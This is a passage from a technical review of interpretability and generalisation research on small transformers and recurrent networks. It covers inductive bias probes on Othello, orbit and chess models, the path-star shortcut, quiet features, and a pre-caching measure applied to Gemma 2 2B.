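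A simpler test is to fit new probes at several checkpoints of the Othello run. If a probe fitted at step 1,000 predicts a disc's state well at that checkpoint and the final probe does not, the network already encoded the feature, but in a different direction. The influence scores would then show how the network arrived at its final encoding, but not what first led it to represent the board.

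## Fine-tuning tests of what a trained model generalises by

Probes and influence scores both require researchers to choose a feature in advance, such as the owner of a square. They do not show which features shape the network's answers when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues devised a test for this, the *inductive bias probe*, and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The test fine-tunes the network on many small artificial tasks and compares the resulting answers. Despite its name, it does not read the residual stream.

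### How the inductive bias probe works

The researcher first has to specify the hidden state behind each input. In the five-cell world the state is the walker's cell, and in Othello it is the board. The procedure is then:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's answers on a fixed set of other sequences.
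4. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Because the labels are random, nothing in the data determines the label of a state that was missing from step 2. The test therefore ignores whether answers are correct and looks only at which sequences receive the same answer. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer to sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state, the two scores are

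$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if sequences in the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if sequences in different states get different answers. Both scores are needed, because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

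For example, take four sequences from the five-cell world. "Right" and "right, stay" end in cell 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" end in cell 3. Suppose that fine-tuning on each of the four possible labellings gives these answers:

| Labels of cells 2 and 3 | Answers, cell 2 | Answers, cell 3 | Same-cell pairs that agree | Different-cell pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
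| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875, and D-IB is 2/16, or 0.125. A network that followed the labels perfectly would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two cells receive the same random label half the time.

The published D-IB scores go up to 0.99, so they can't be raw rates. Vafa and colleagues say they rescaled both scores but give no formula, and their appendix describes the scale in the opposite direction from their results table. The published scores fit the table's version, in which 1 is perfect. The simplest such rescaling doubles both scores and then subtracts 1 from R-IB, which turns the example's scores into 0.75 and 0.25.

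On that scale, the two scores add up to 1 whenever the state makes no difference to the answers. The example's scores add up to exactly 1, so its R-IB looks good only because the network gives most sequences the same answer. Any excess over 1 measures how much the state affects the answers.

### Results on the lattice and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues compared a 12-layer transformer with four networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent designs, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer relatives. After next-token training, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in both worlds. The "untrained" networks began fine-tuning from random weights.

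| Network | Lattice R-IB, untrained → trained | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
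| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the five-cell lattice, next-token training made the cell matter more for every network, but the increase was smallest for the transformer. The transformer's sum exceeded 1 by 0.01 before training and 0.16 after, compared with 0.17 and 0.70 for the LSTM. This may be because a recurrent network has to keep the walker's position in its memory, while a transformer can recount the moves at each step.

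The scores were better on shorter lattices. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Chang, one of the researchers, describes the bias towards the true state as "pretty good" with two or three cells and reports a divergence as the number grows. We would expect this if networks generalise by legal moves. With two or three cells, each cell has its own set of legal moves, so the next-token partition and the true state are the same. They first differ with four cells, where the two middle cells allow the same moves. But longer lattices are also harder to track, which could also explain the decline.

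On Othello, next-token training left the transformer's R-IB near 0.70 but lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. If the simple rescaling is right, sequences with the same board received the same answer about 85% of the time both before and after training. Sequences with different boards received different answers 42% of the time before training and 31% after (the ideal is 50%), so the trained network merged more boards than the untrained one. By contrast, the sum of the two scores rose with training for the RNN, the LSTM and Mamba, and hardly changed for Mamba-2.

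### Pairs with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues divided the pairs in D-IB by the next-token partition to find out which states the trained networks treat as equivalent. One score covers pairs of different states that allow the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal moves also differ. If a network generalises by legal moves, the first score should be lower.

| Transformer | Different state, same legal moves | Different state, different legal moves |
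|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Othello | 0.458 | 0.625 |

The first score was lower for all five networks in both worlds, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks group together distinct states that have the same legal next tokens. On Othello the gap was largest for the RNN, at 0.521 against 0.798, so the tendency is not limited to transformers.

This grouping explains very little of the transformer's low overall D-IB on Othello. The overall score of 0.624 is almost equal to the 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so at most about 1% of the pairs had the same moves. Even if the network had separated those pairs perfectly, D-IB would barely have risen. Most of the boards it merged therefore had different legal moves.

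A looser version of the explanation could still be right. The theory of Zhao and colleagues predicts that training brings together boards whose legal moves only partly overlap, and boards from related openings often share several moves. If this explains the result, the chance that two boards receive the same answer should rise steadily with the share of legal moves they have in common. Vafa and colleagues compare only boards with identical sets of legal moves and boards with different sets, so their results cannot show whether it does.

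Distance in the lattice may also contribute to the gap between the two kinds of pair. Two different middle cells, which have the same legal moves, are 1.3 steps apart on average, while cells with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that gave nearby cells similar answers would therefore show a gap even if it ignored legal moves. Comparing only neighbouring cells would remove this problem, because neighbours can have the same legal moves, like cells 2 and 3, or different ones, like cells 1 and 2.

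In Othello, boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, such as the number of discs and whose turn it is. Vafa and colleagues report the divided scores only for trained networks. An untrained network might show a similar gap because similar sequences produce similar answers, in which case next-token training would not be the cause.

### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

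Vafa and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in a second experiment. They took a network trained to predict the next move in one million games and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. They checked whether the predicted board was exactly right and whether it had the same legal moves as the true one. The legal moves often matched even when the board was wrong, so the network recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves. The description of the results names Mamba models, so this may not be evidence about transformers.

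Frequent mistakes are compatible with the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy, because that figure is for individual squares. A board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, a method with that accuracy would get the entire board right only 77% of the time.

Even random mistakes would often leave the legal moves unchanged, because many discs could change colour at any point in a game without affecting the next move. The result therefore supports a preference for useful squares only if the legal moves match more often than they would with random mistakes. Flipping the same number of randomly chosen discs on each true board would provide this missing baseline.

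### Why a few labels favour the stronger features

A network can generalise by legal moves even if it also encodes the rest of the board, as a simplified version of fine-tuning shows. Suppose we freeze the network and train only a new output layer on its final vectors $h(x)$, starting from zero weights. After one gradient step on the labels $y_n$, the weights and the score for a new input are

$$w = \eta \sum_n \big(y_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\, h(x_n), \qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

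A positive score means the answer is 1. Inputs with similar final vectors get similar scores, and the numbers in those vectors that vary most have the most effect on the score.

Suppose boards P and Q have the same legal moves but differ elsewhere. Their final vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), where the first number depends on the legal moves and the second on the rest of the board. If only P is labelled, with a 1, the scores are 1.01 for P and 0.99 for Q, in units of $\eta/2$, so P's label affects Q's score almost as much as P's own. If P is labelled 1 and Q is labelled 0, the first numbers cancel and the scores become 0.02 and −0.02. The output layer can separate the boards in this case only because it had a label for each.

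This removes the apparent conflict with linear probes. A probe learns from many labelled boards and can find a weak direction, whereas fine-tuning on 100 random labels mostly generalises along the strong ones. It also links the fine-tuning results to the strength of useful features. Rofin and colleagues found that probes read useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and that the gap grew with depth. A fine-tuned network's answers usually come from the last layer, where this gap is largest. Rofin and colleagues attribute the bias towards the next-token partition to the direct part of the gradient, but they did not run the fine-tuning test on their own network.

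Interpretability research on OthelloGPT also supports this. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves. The final layers could therefore group boards by legal moves while the middle layers still represent the whole board.

Vafa and colleagues also see support in earlier work on the "bag of heuristics" in OthelloGPT. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes one such rule, in which a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Hundreds of these local rules could be less reliable on unfamiliar boards than a single general procedure. But this rule computes who owns squares, not which moves are legal, so it is evidence that the network tracks the board in a messy way and only weak evidence about whether it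 merges boards.

### What the Othello inputs test

The Othello scores come from a narrow set of inputs. In randomly chosen games, two move sequences almost never reach the same board unless one is a reordering of the other, so a network that only tracked which moves had occurred would appear to recognise the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues listed all ten-move openings, picked one board that many of them reach, and used every legal reordering of the moves that lead to it. The resulting 210 openings all fill the same ten squares.

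The precaution works for complete openings but not for the shorter sequences within them. The test uses every beginning of each opening, from one move to ten, for a total of 2,100 sequences. Two sequences chosen at random have different lengths 90% of the time, and their boards then always differ because they hold different numbers of discs. D-IB therefore depends mainly on whether a network's answers vary with the number of moves played. A network that used only which squares were full, and not the colour of the discs, could still score well on both measures.

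This may help explain why an untrained transformer scored so well. Its input includes each token's position, so it can separate early sequences from late ones without having been trained on Othello. Its advantage over the trained network on D-IB does not show that it represented the colours on the board better.

R-IB has a similar problem. Othello has only four possible first moves, so the 210 one-move sequences contain at most four different inputs. Many of the pairs that count towards R-IB must therefore be two identical sequences, for which any network gives the same output. This raises the score of every network in the table.

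All the openings also come from the first ten moves of the game and are built around a single board. Late in the game, when lines are longer and a move can flip many more discs, the networks might merge fewer boards or different ones.

### More labels and other tasks

The number of labels makes a large difference to the transformer's scores:

| Labelled examples | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
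| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

With 500 examples, D-IB rises to 0.853, slightly above the untrained network's score with 100. R-IB falls at the same time, so part of the rise comes from the answers becoming more varied in general. But the sum of the two scores exceeds 1 by 0.43, up from 0.33, which suggests that the answers also depend more on the board. Longer fine-tuning on the same 100 examples has little effect. D-IB is 0.619 after 50 steps and 0.629 after 500.

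The model therefore merges boards partly because it has few labels, as the simplified calculation predicts. Vafa and colleagues do not break down the 500-example score by legal moves, so we can't tell whether the preference for the next-token partition also weakens.

They also fine-tuned the networks to predict three properties of the board after every move. "Majority tiles" is which colour has more discs, "board balance" is whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and "edge balance" is whether black has more discs along the edge.

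| Task | Untrained transformer, accuracy | Trained transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority tiles | 0.754 | 0.956 |
| Board balance | 0.855 | 0.965 |
| Edge balance | 0.967 | 0.996 |

On majority tiles, next-token training reduced the error from 24.6% to 4.4%. The legal moves do not determine which colour has more discs, and every disc counts, whether or not it affects the next move. Next-token training must therefore have given the transformer information about the board beyond the legal moves, or at least weights from which it could quickly learn to compute it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the transformer learned only the next-token partition.

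The same experiment casts doubt on the inductive bias scores as a guide to performance on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better. They summarise the scores by the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlation with accuracy on the three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but without the sign. The correlations recomputed from the published scores of the ten networks are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to transfer worse.

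Much of this negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, which was among the worst networks on all three tasks. Its D-IB of 0.990 makes the denominator tiny, so its ratio is about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. Without it, the correlations are weaker but still negative, between −0.43 and −0.55. The sum of R-IB and D-IB is less sensitive to such extremes, but its correlation with accuracy is close to zero on the first two tasks and only 0.32 on the third. The transformer shows the negative relationship most clearly, since next-token training lowered its inductive bias scores but improved its transfer on every task.

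### The orbit experiment and the replies to it

Vafa and colleagues also trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

This experiment has attracted more discussion than the board-game one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling such a small network a "foundation model", since a much larger one might behave differently. That objection limits what we can conclude about current language models, but not about small transformers.

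In *From Kepler to Newton*, the most detailed reply, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original result to the format of the data and the length of the context. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With two positions, a linear probe explained 99.9% of the variance in the force. With 100, it explained about 90%, but probes could then recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly.

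Either the force or the ellipse is enough to predict where the planet goes next, and the longer context gave more accurate predictions over many steps. Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that "world models are not unique", so a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may have learned another valid description of the orbit. Similarly, a low score for the board in Othello shows only that the network does not generalise by the board. It could instead generalise by the next-token partition, the overlap between legal moves or the stage of the game.

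However, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test. Their probes show that force or orbital shape can be read from the network, but they don't show that the network generalises by either.

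## Small models that learn more, or less, than the next token needs

OthelloGPT represents squares that do not affect the next move. Other small models also store features in the residual stream that they don't need to predict the next token, and they can fail to learn a feature that they do need. Theories of belief-state geometry predict that the residual stream represents everything that bears on the future of the sequence, including tokens beyond the next one.

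### Predictions fixed before training

A self-published forum study of June 2026 tested the rule on transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters in seven domains: Othello, Bach's music, city streets, aircraft flights, sequences of permutations, mazes and web-server logs. For the mazes and the logs, the author posted numerical predictions in a public repository before training. The study is small, and its author wrote most of the code with the AI model Claude.

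The study has three main controls. First, the author trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose random weights still pass on some information about the input, and reported the gap between the scores for the trained and untrained networks. Second, the author trained networks on two shuffled versions of the data, one with tokens reordered within each sequence and the other with tokens mixed across the whole dataset. If a probe does almost as well after shuffling within sequences, it is mostly detecting which tokens occurred. The third control, the activation transplant, replaces the residual stream at one position with the stream from another sequence. If the predictions then fit the other sequence's state, the network uses the information in the stream.

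These are the most relevant results, averaged over five seeds. The probes were small non-linear networks, so they do not show that a feature lies along one direction.

| Domain | Feature | Predicted | Fixed in advance? | Gap over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | owner of each square | present | no | +0.344 |
| Music | beat in the measure | absent | no | +0.006 |
| Mazes | starting cell, late in the path | absent | yes | +0.152 |
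| Web logs | size of the first request | present | yes | +0.168 |
| Web logs | running count of large responses | absent | yes | +0.220 |

The maze network had two million parameters and learned from 100,000 eight-by-eight mazes. The next step of a path depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path began. The author therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one. The gap of 0.15 was larger than predicted, but a score of 0.20 is still low, so the network kept only a weak trace of the starting cell.

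The author then weakened the rule. In the new version, which the author calls "carry-through", attention copies tokens from fixed places in the input to later positions whether or not they are needed there. Useless features that the network would have to compute from several tokens should still be absent. The author tested both predictions on logs from a NASA web server. The size of the first request in a session was present, as predicted, but so was the running count of large responses, which should have been absent.

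The count normally rises during a session, so a probe could partly predict it from position alone. After seeing a gap of 0.291, the author checked for this by probing at a single fixed position and by removing the part of the count that position predicts. The gap fell to 0.220 under the stricter check, still more than twice the threshold.

The rule also failed in the other direction, because the model lacked a measure of distance in the maze that the author had expected to find. The rule's clearest success was the beat in Bach's music. The author judged that predicting the next pitch did not require the beat, and training the model barely improved the probe for it. Transplants matched by beat also changed the model's predictions less than a random control. But the author had not fixed the prediction about the beat in advance.

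Some of the networks may not have learned their tasks well enough for a fair test. The Othello network's top move was legal only 82.2% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the original OthelloGPT. For the web logs, the author reports the same perplexity, 1.54 to 1.58, on real and shuffled data. This suggests that earlier requests barely helped predict the next one, so it is hard to say what the network needed to store.

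### Could pre-caching and circuit sharing explain the failures?

Nobody has measured the influence of each part of the gradient in these networks or retrained them with a route blocked, so any explanation by route is an inference. Circuit sharing seems the most likely reason the networks represent the starting cell on later steps. The network needs the starting cell on the first step, when it is also the current cell. An attention head that learns to fetch it for that step uses the same weights on every later step, so it may keep fetching it. Pre-caching is less likely, because later steps do not need the starting cell and could read it from the input if they did.

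Carry-through describes much the same behaviour but attributes it to the architecture. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained network has the same architecture, and the gap between the trained and untrained networks measures what training added. Circuit sharing explains why training would add it.

The running count is harder to classify. It may have been useful, because a visitor who has received many large files may be more likely to receive another. A head that spreads its attention evenly, like the one that solves the Majority task, would collect most of the information for such a count. If the count helps at some positions, circuit sharing could spread it to the rest, and pre-caching could make it available to later predictions. The unchanged perplexity on shuffled logs is evidence against this explanation, since it leaves little room for the count to improve predictions.

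The musical beat fits the same account. If it never helps predict a pitch, and no later position needs it as an intermediate result, none of the three routes would lead the network to learn it. We should therefore expect a feature to be absent only when it is useless throughout the sequence, a much weaker rule than the original. This rule is consistent with the results for the starting cell and the beat, but it did not predict them in advance.

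The maze network is small enough to test the circuit-sharing explanation. Untied training could use one set of weights for the first step of the path and another for the rest. If circuit sharing produced the trace of the starting cell, the trace should then mostly disappear from the late steps.

### A needed feature that training does not find

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which the next token depends on a feature that ordinary training fails to learn. Each input lists the edges of a star-shaped graph in random order, followed by a start node at the centre and a goal node at the end of one arm. The network has to output the path from start to goal.

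Suppose the edges are 7→4, 5→2, 2→9 and 5→7, the start is 5 and the goal is 4. The answer is 5, 7, 4. Going forwards from 5, the network has to choose between 2 and 7, and only the far end of each arm shows which is right. Going backwards from 4 is easy, because the only edge into 4 comes from 7.

During training, the network receives the correct earlier tokens as input, a practice called teacher forcing. Given 7, it can find the edge that starts with 7 and output 4 without using the goal. This shortcut works for every node after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

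Two transformers and a Mamba model, each trained on 200,000 graphs, fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms, they found the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, the same as guessing an arm. Longer training did not help, even though the models that needed less compute went through the data up to 500 times.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen neighbour of the start, the models followed that arm almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the models had to choose the neighbour themselves, their accuracy was about $1/d$. They had learned the shortcut but no other method for the first choice, where the shortcut did not apply.

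The gradient explains why the shortcut is so damaging. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_v$ of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $p_v$ is the predicted probability and $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. When the shortcut predicts the later nodes perfectly, these slopes are zero, and no gradient from those losses reaches any earlier computation. Pre-caching from those tokens therefore stops, and so does their contribution to circuit sharing. Only the loss on the first choice remains to teach the network to trace the path.

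That loss guides training poorly, because a partly correct method does not lower it. The network has to take several backward steps to choose the first node, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations works. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under assumptions of this kind, learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

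They also removed each obstacle in turn. When they trained the models to output the path backwards from the goal, even networks trained from scratch solved the task. In "teacherless" training, they made the shortcut impossible by replacing the answer tokens in the input with a blank symbol. Most models then could not fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs, some models learned the whole task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal. The architecture can therefore express the solution, and gradient descent can find it if lowering the loss on the later nodes still requires it.

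The feature "which arm leads to the goal" is NTP-useful by the strict definition, because every optimal predictor has to compute it. The failure to learn it therefore shows that a feature can be useful without having a usable training signal. Shi and Cao's deterministic walks are another example, in a one-layer model, but there the signal is missing from the start rather than removed by a shortcut.

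### Later work on the path task

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) noted that, in the original setting, the failure occurs even with two arms and five nodes. Five months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether this kind of transformer could learn the task with teacher forcing.

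Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary next-token transformers can learn to find paths through graphs when given much more data and a different loss. They generated new graphs throughout training, up to a limit of 50 million, and computed the loss on the edge list as well as the path. The transformers then reached more than 95% accuracy on many graphs, though the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph.

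Including the edge list in the loss was critical, possibly because of circuit sharing. Most nodes in an arm occur in two edges, so to predict the list well, a network has to track which nodes have already appeared and where. The attention heads that learn to match nodes in the list could then help trace the path. Trainin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also trained diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. These models learned to start at the goal and work backwards, and they needed far fewer examples than next-token models. When both kinds of model had to output the reversed path, or only the first choice, they needed similar amounts of data. Next-token models therefore need more examples for the full path because they have to make the difficult choice before writing the rest.

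Another remedy is to train each position to predict later tokens as well as the next one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added separate output heads for tokens further ahead, but still used the ordinary head to generate one token at a time. On graphs with two arms, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, while those trained to predict the next two reached 100% with half a million examples.

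The shortcut explains only part of this advantage. In binary trees, the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Next-token models improved on these trees with more data and more parameters, but models trained to predict several tokens still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small networks. On logic puzzles that ask for values that meet a set of conditions, accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training and 87.5% with training to predict seven tokens.

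Huang and colleagues analysed the cause in a two-layer network and a graph with three nodes per arm, where the token after next is the goal. In their simplified network, the extra head reads the first layer's output directly, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the edge leading to it. With next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, as in an induction head.

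Other researchers have changed the training data or the model's computation. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts hints about future nodes into the training sequences, which helps on star graphs. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) lets a model feed its hidden states back for several steps before choosing a token, and trains those states to predict future tokens. This substantially improved results on mazes and Sudoku.

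It is less clear how often the problem occurs outside such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it could affect stories, where a writer may have to plan the backstory before describing the conflict it later resolves. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simple creative tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent. The natural plan is to choose the parent first, but a model that receives the first sibling during training can learn to predict the second from it without choosing the parent. In ordinary text, the same feature usually helps prediction in many places, so a shortcut is less likely to remove nearly all of the feature's training signal.

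### Chess networks trained on legal moves or on the board

If next-token training gives too weak a signal for learning the board, we can add another signal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compared four ways to train chess networks. The networks had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, which is larger than most in this field. One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the network to give equal probability to every legal token, rather than to predict a single correct one. (A move normally consists of two tokens, its starting square and its destination.) The other two added a linear readout of the whole board from the final layer, and trained the network and the readout together.

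These results are for networks trained on ten million random games. The last column gives the average length of a game against an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

| Training objective | Legal moves | Piece accuracy of the board probe | Moves under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.86% | 88.1% | 51.5 |
| All legal tokens | 99.85% | 84.5% | 81.4 |
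| Next token and board | 99.85% | 100.0% | 50.1 |
| All legal tokens and board | 99.89% | 100.0% | 95.4 |

Adding the board loss made every piece readable in the next-token network's final layer, but it hardly changed how often the network played legal moves and did not make the network harder to attack. The network evidently had room for the complete board, so lack of space does not explain why the board was less readable after ordinary training.

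Training on all legal tokens made the board slightly harder to read on five of the six datasets, possibly because the final layer represented less of the board when the next prediction required less of it. In random games, a piece with ten legal moves is more likely to move than a piece with one, so ordinary next-token prediction has to reflect how many moves each piece has. The legal-token objective doesn't require this count, because it gives both pieces' starting squares the same probability.

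The legal-token networks lasted longer under attack, but the direct attack eventually defeated almost all of them. Many failed soon after move 150, the maximum length of the training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks do not rely on a board representation that is independent of game length.

They also tried choosing moves that made the board readout as inaccurate as possible. Against the next-token network in the table, this forced an error in 54.1% of games, fewer than the 67.3% from random moves. When the network played an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe recovered, so the probe was often right about the board when the network's prediction was wrong.

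Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the readout and the move predictions are mostly independent. As further evidence, they report that the gradients of the two losses at the final layer are almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because a gradient reflects the remaining errors rather than the features behind a prediction, and unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The failed attacks are better evidence, but they also concern only the final layer. Nanda and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's predicted moves by editing its internal representation of the board, and a chess network might also use such a representation in its middle layers.

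Explicit examples of illegal actions may give a better signal for the rules. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to tell valid sequences of actions from invalid ones in five planning domains. They then extracted rules accurate enough for standard planning software to solve problems with new starting states and goals. However, the illegal examples do not fully explain this success. The most successful network also used a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action, and standard attention did not generalise to long sequences.

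### Features that form before the loss falls

A useful feature can also form well before it improves any prediction. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. In six of the tasks, the loss improved little over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, linear probes could read some intermediate results of the standard algorithms. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

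Binary addition shows why such a feature may not lower the loss at first. Each output bit depends on the two input bits and the carry from the previous column, and it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the carry alone, or given the carry and one input bit. The carry is NTP-useful because the finished network needs it, but it does not lower the loss until the network combines it with both input bits.

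The network may get partial information about the carry just by attending to the right input bits. If both bits in the previous column are 1, the carry is 1, and if both are 0, it is 0. A probe that can read those two bits can therefore get the carry right at least 75% of the time, even if the network has not learned to combine them with earlier carries. An early improvement in the probe's accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network has learned the complete operation.

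To test whether trained networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues removed each feature's direction from the residual stream and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction:

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | 41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | 75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | bit of the first number | 0.0 |
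| Addition, 32 bits | bit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | bit of the first number | 6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 20.3 |
| Graph search, 11 nodes | queue of nodes to visit | 43.6 |
| Largest-sum run, 64 numbers | whether the previous number is negative | 4.1 |

The carry and the queue clearly matter. The result for the first number's bit varies too much between input sizes to support a general claim, perhaps because some networks also store that bit in other directions. In multiplication and graph search, the loss was falling slowly before the sharp drop, so the features learned early in those tasks may already have been helping a little.

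The last task in the table gives the clearest evidence of how a feature was learned. The network reads a list of numbers and then outputs the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. The training loss covers only the output, so the direct part of the gradient is zero while the network reads the list. The network still learned to record, at each number, whether the previous one was negative. That feature must have come from losses on the output, through pre-caching or circuit sharing.

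Probes often read quiet features less accurately at the largest training budgets than at smaller ones, though still more accurately than in untrained networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations, which a probe for the original feature would read less well.

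## Evidence from a pretrained language model

Rofin and colleagues traced influence through OthelloGPT by training it twice and splitting the gradient at every step of the second run. Doing the same for a large language model would take more computation than its original training, and would require the same data in the same order. Outsiders have only the finished weights of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2.6 billion parameters and 26 layers, so Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs nothing else. They removed one feature at one position, then compared the change in the model's prediction of the next token with the change in its predictions of later tokens.

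### The ratio Q

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is its weight in the sum, which is zero on most inputs. The chosen autoencoder reads layer 15 and has 16,384 features.

For each feature, they collected texts in which it is highly active, including the ten tokens after the point where its activation peaks. They set the activation to zero at that point only and left the text unchanged. Let $d_j$ be the KL divergence between the original and the altered prediction of token $j$, which is zero if the two are identical. For a feature $w$ at position $i$,

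$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing the feature changes the next prediction by 0.20 nats and the later ones by 0.10 in total, Q is 0.5. A feature whose removal changed every prediction in the window equally would have a Q of about 9, because the numerator is a sum over many later tokens.

The link to influence comes from the chain rule. Let $g_c$ be the slope of the immediate loss (for the direct part) or of the later losses (for the pre-cached part) with respect to the residual stream. If the feature differs from its final value by $\Delta$, the influence of either part is

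$$I_c = \Delta\, w^\top J J^\top g_c$$

where $J$ is again the matrix of slopes of the residual stream with respect to the weights. The proof treats $J J^\top$ as a common factor and cancels it, which leaves the ratio of $\Delta\, w^\top g_c$ for the two parts. Each of these terms is a first-order estimate of how much a loss rises when the feature is missing. If the model's probabilities equal the true ones, the expected rise in a cross-entropy loss is exactly the KL divergence, so the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence is approximately Q.

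No language model fits its data perfectly, and setting a feature to zero where it is most active is not a small change. For small changes, the first-order estimate is twice the true rise, but the factor of two cancels in the ratio. The cancellation of $J J^\top$ is exact only if this matrix leaves the direction of $w$ unchanged, a condition missing from the proof. Q also does not capture any effect beyond the ten-token window, such as that of a variable name that a program uses again fifty lines later.

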